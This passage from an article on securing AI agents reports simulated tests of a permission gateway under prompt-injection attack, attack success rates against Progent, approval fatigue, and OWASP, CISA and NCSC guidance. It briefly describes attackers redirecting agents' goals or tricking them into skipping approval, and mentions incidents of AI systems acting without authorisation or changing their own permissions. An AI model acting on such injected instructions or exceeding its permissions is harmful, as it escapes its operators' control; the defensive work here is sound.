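They do, according to Muruaga's tests. The table gives the share of tasks that agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed while under attack in AgentDojo's four simulated settings.

| Setting | No gateway | Gateway, with simulated approvals | Gateway, with no approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 96.2% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
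| Travel | 59.8% | 60.0% | 55.7% |
| Slack | 73.0% | 60.0% | 56.5% |

Across all 949 combinations of task and attack, task completion fell by 8.6 percentage points with approvals and 13.9 without. Muruaga reports a comparison in two settings with Progent, another system that restricts agents' tools. Agents using Progent completed similar shares of tasks, 59.7 per cent in banking and 88.5 per cent in office work, so the loss doesn't seem specific to one design. It could be larger at first in a real company, because Muruaga corrected faulty rules before the final runs.

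One reply is that the loss varies widely. Travel tasks lost nothing when approvals were available, so a company could start with similar work. Muruaga also suggests enforcing the forbidden combinations from the first day, while the check on an agent's declared purpose only issues warnings until the company has refined it. Losing nearly one task in ten may do more harm than the risk it removes for an agent that drafts summaries, but it is easier to accept for one that pays refunds, since a person can finish the failed tasks.

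### Will people read the approval requests?

People who get too many approval requests may start accepting them without reading, which security staff call approval fatigue. Muruaga's tests can't measure this because the approver was software. In the study of outside model routers, most Codex sessions already ran without approval requests. Users may have turned the requests off because they found them a nuisance, but the study didn't collect their reasons.

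The usual reply is to ask for approval less often. Muruaga suggests a threshold at which fewer than 15 per cent of actions need approval and fewer than 1 per cent run without approval when they should have needed it. Even so, an agent that takes 200 actions a day could produce up to 30 requests, and a team with ten such agents could receive up to 300. Pasquini and colleagues think people can approve rare events, such as a new skill for an agent, but doubt that people can approve every write to agent memory. They suggest sharing less memory between tasks instead.

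Caps can replace some approvals. A company that could bear losing €500 a day might let an agent pay small refunds without approval up to that total and ask a manager only about larger ones. The manager would see fewer requests and have more reason to read each one.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also recommend that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. Otherwise an attacker might trick the agent into classifying an action as too minor to need approval.

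### Who writes and maintains the rules?

Each setting in Muruaga's tests needed only 3 to 9 forbidden pairs and at most 8 longer sequences. The office setting had 32 tools but needed only 7 pairs and 8 sequences, because the rules apply to types of action rather than individual tools. Checking a request against the rules took under a millisecond.

It is harder to know when the list is complete. Muruaga proposes measuring what share of the forbidden outcomes the rules cover, but someone first has to think of those outcomes. Someone also has to classify each tool correctly. In ASB, two types of tool that sent data out got through because they were labelled in the test as tools for writing.

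Software can do some of this work. Muruaga reports that attacks on Progent succeeded in 1.0 per cent of AgentDojo cases and 3.9 per cent of ASB cases when Progent generated its own rules, and in none when people wrote them. Automatic rules may be good enough for companies that would otherwise have none. Platform makers can also do some of the work once for all their customers, for example by creating narrower default cloud roles. Each customer still has to decide what its agents need and remove permissions they no longer use.

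### What official guidance recommends

In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, published its Top 10 for agentic applications (OWASP, 2025). The risks include attackers redirecting an agent's goals, agents misusing legitimate tools, and leaked credentials that let agents act far beyond their intended scope. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 agentic applications* explains that OWASP also introduced "least agency", the principle that an agent should get only the autonomy its task requires. For example, least privilege might let an agent issue refunds but not read code, while least agency also covers whether it should issue those refunds without asking.

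The joint guidance from the six agencies, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, is stricter than most companies' practice. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive process before giving it to an agent. Under the guidance, agents should not be able to change their own permissions, a rule that would have blocked one of Paperclip's flaws. They should also be unable to alter logs, and any delegation they start without approval should have an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

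The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave a simpler test that month. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, an agent is "not ready for deployment" if its owner can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. The centre published more detailed interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports these recommendations:

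- Each agent should have its own identity, and its credentials should have the shortest workable life.
- A proxy should add credentials to requests where possible, so that the agent never sees them.
- The network should refuse connections by default. The centre describes four levels of restriction, from unrestricted access to no outside connection and a model that runs locally.
- Owners should be able to stop an agent immediately, which may mean cutting its network access and its connection to the model as well as ending the program.

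Turner adds that companies may want to run early experiments during office hours, when people can watch. Mascellino (2026) notes in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that formal guidance will eventually replace this advice.

### How much of the guidance anyone has tested

The evidence for the measures in the guidance varies widely. Expiry dates, caps and separate credentials are long-established, and their limits on a stolen credential follow from how services check it. Muruaga's tests support enforcing permissions outside the model and forbidding dangerous combinations, though only in simulations. The rule for shrinking permissions gave the expected result in all 99 test chains of two to eight steps, but Muruaga wrote both the software and the tests.

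The six agencies also suggest that several agents should agree before one takes a moderately risky action, and that a person should also approve it when the stakes are high. But in the study of misleading model labels, orchestrators usually ignored disagreement between agents, so requiring agreement is a weak safeguard if an orchestrating model can overrule the other agents. Software outside the model could enforce the requirement, though agents that share a model might also share its mistakes.

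The agencies write that the results of agent security tests can change with small differences in wording and that the tests only partly reflect real use, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". NIST (2026), the US standards institute, asked for comments by 2 April on a possible project about agents' identities and permissions. Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity authorization standards* reports that the project is meant to produce a practical guide based on systems that the institute's cybersecurity centre would build in its laboratories from commercial products.
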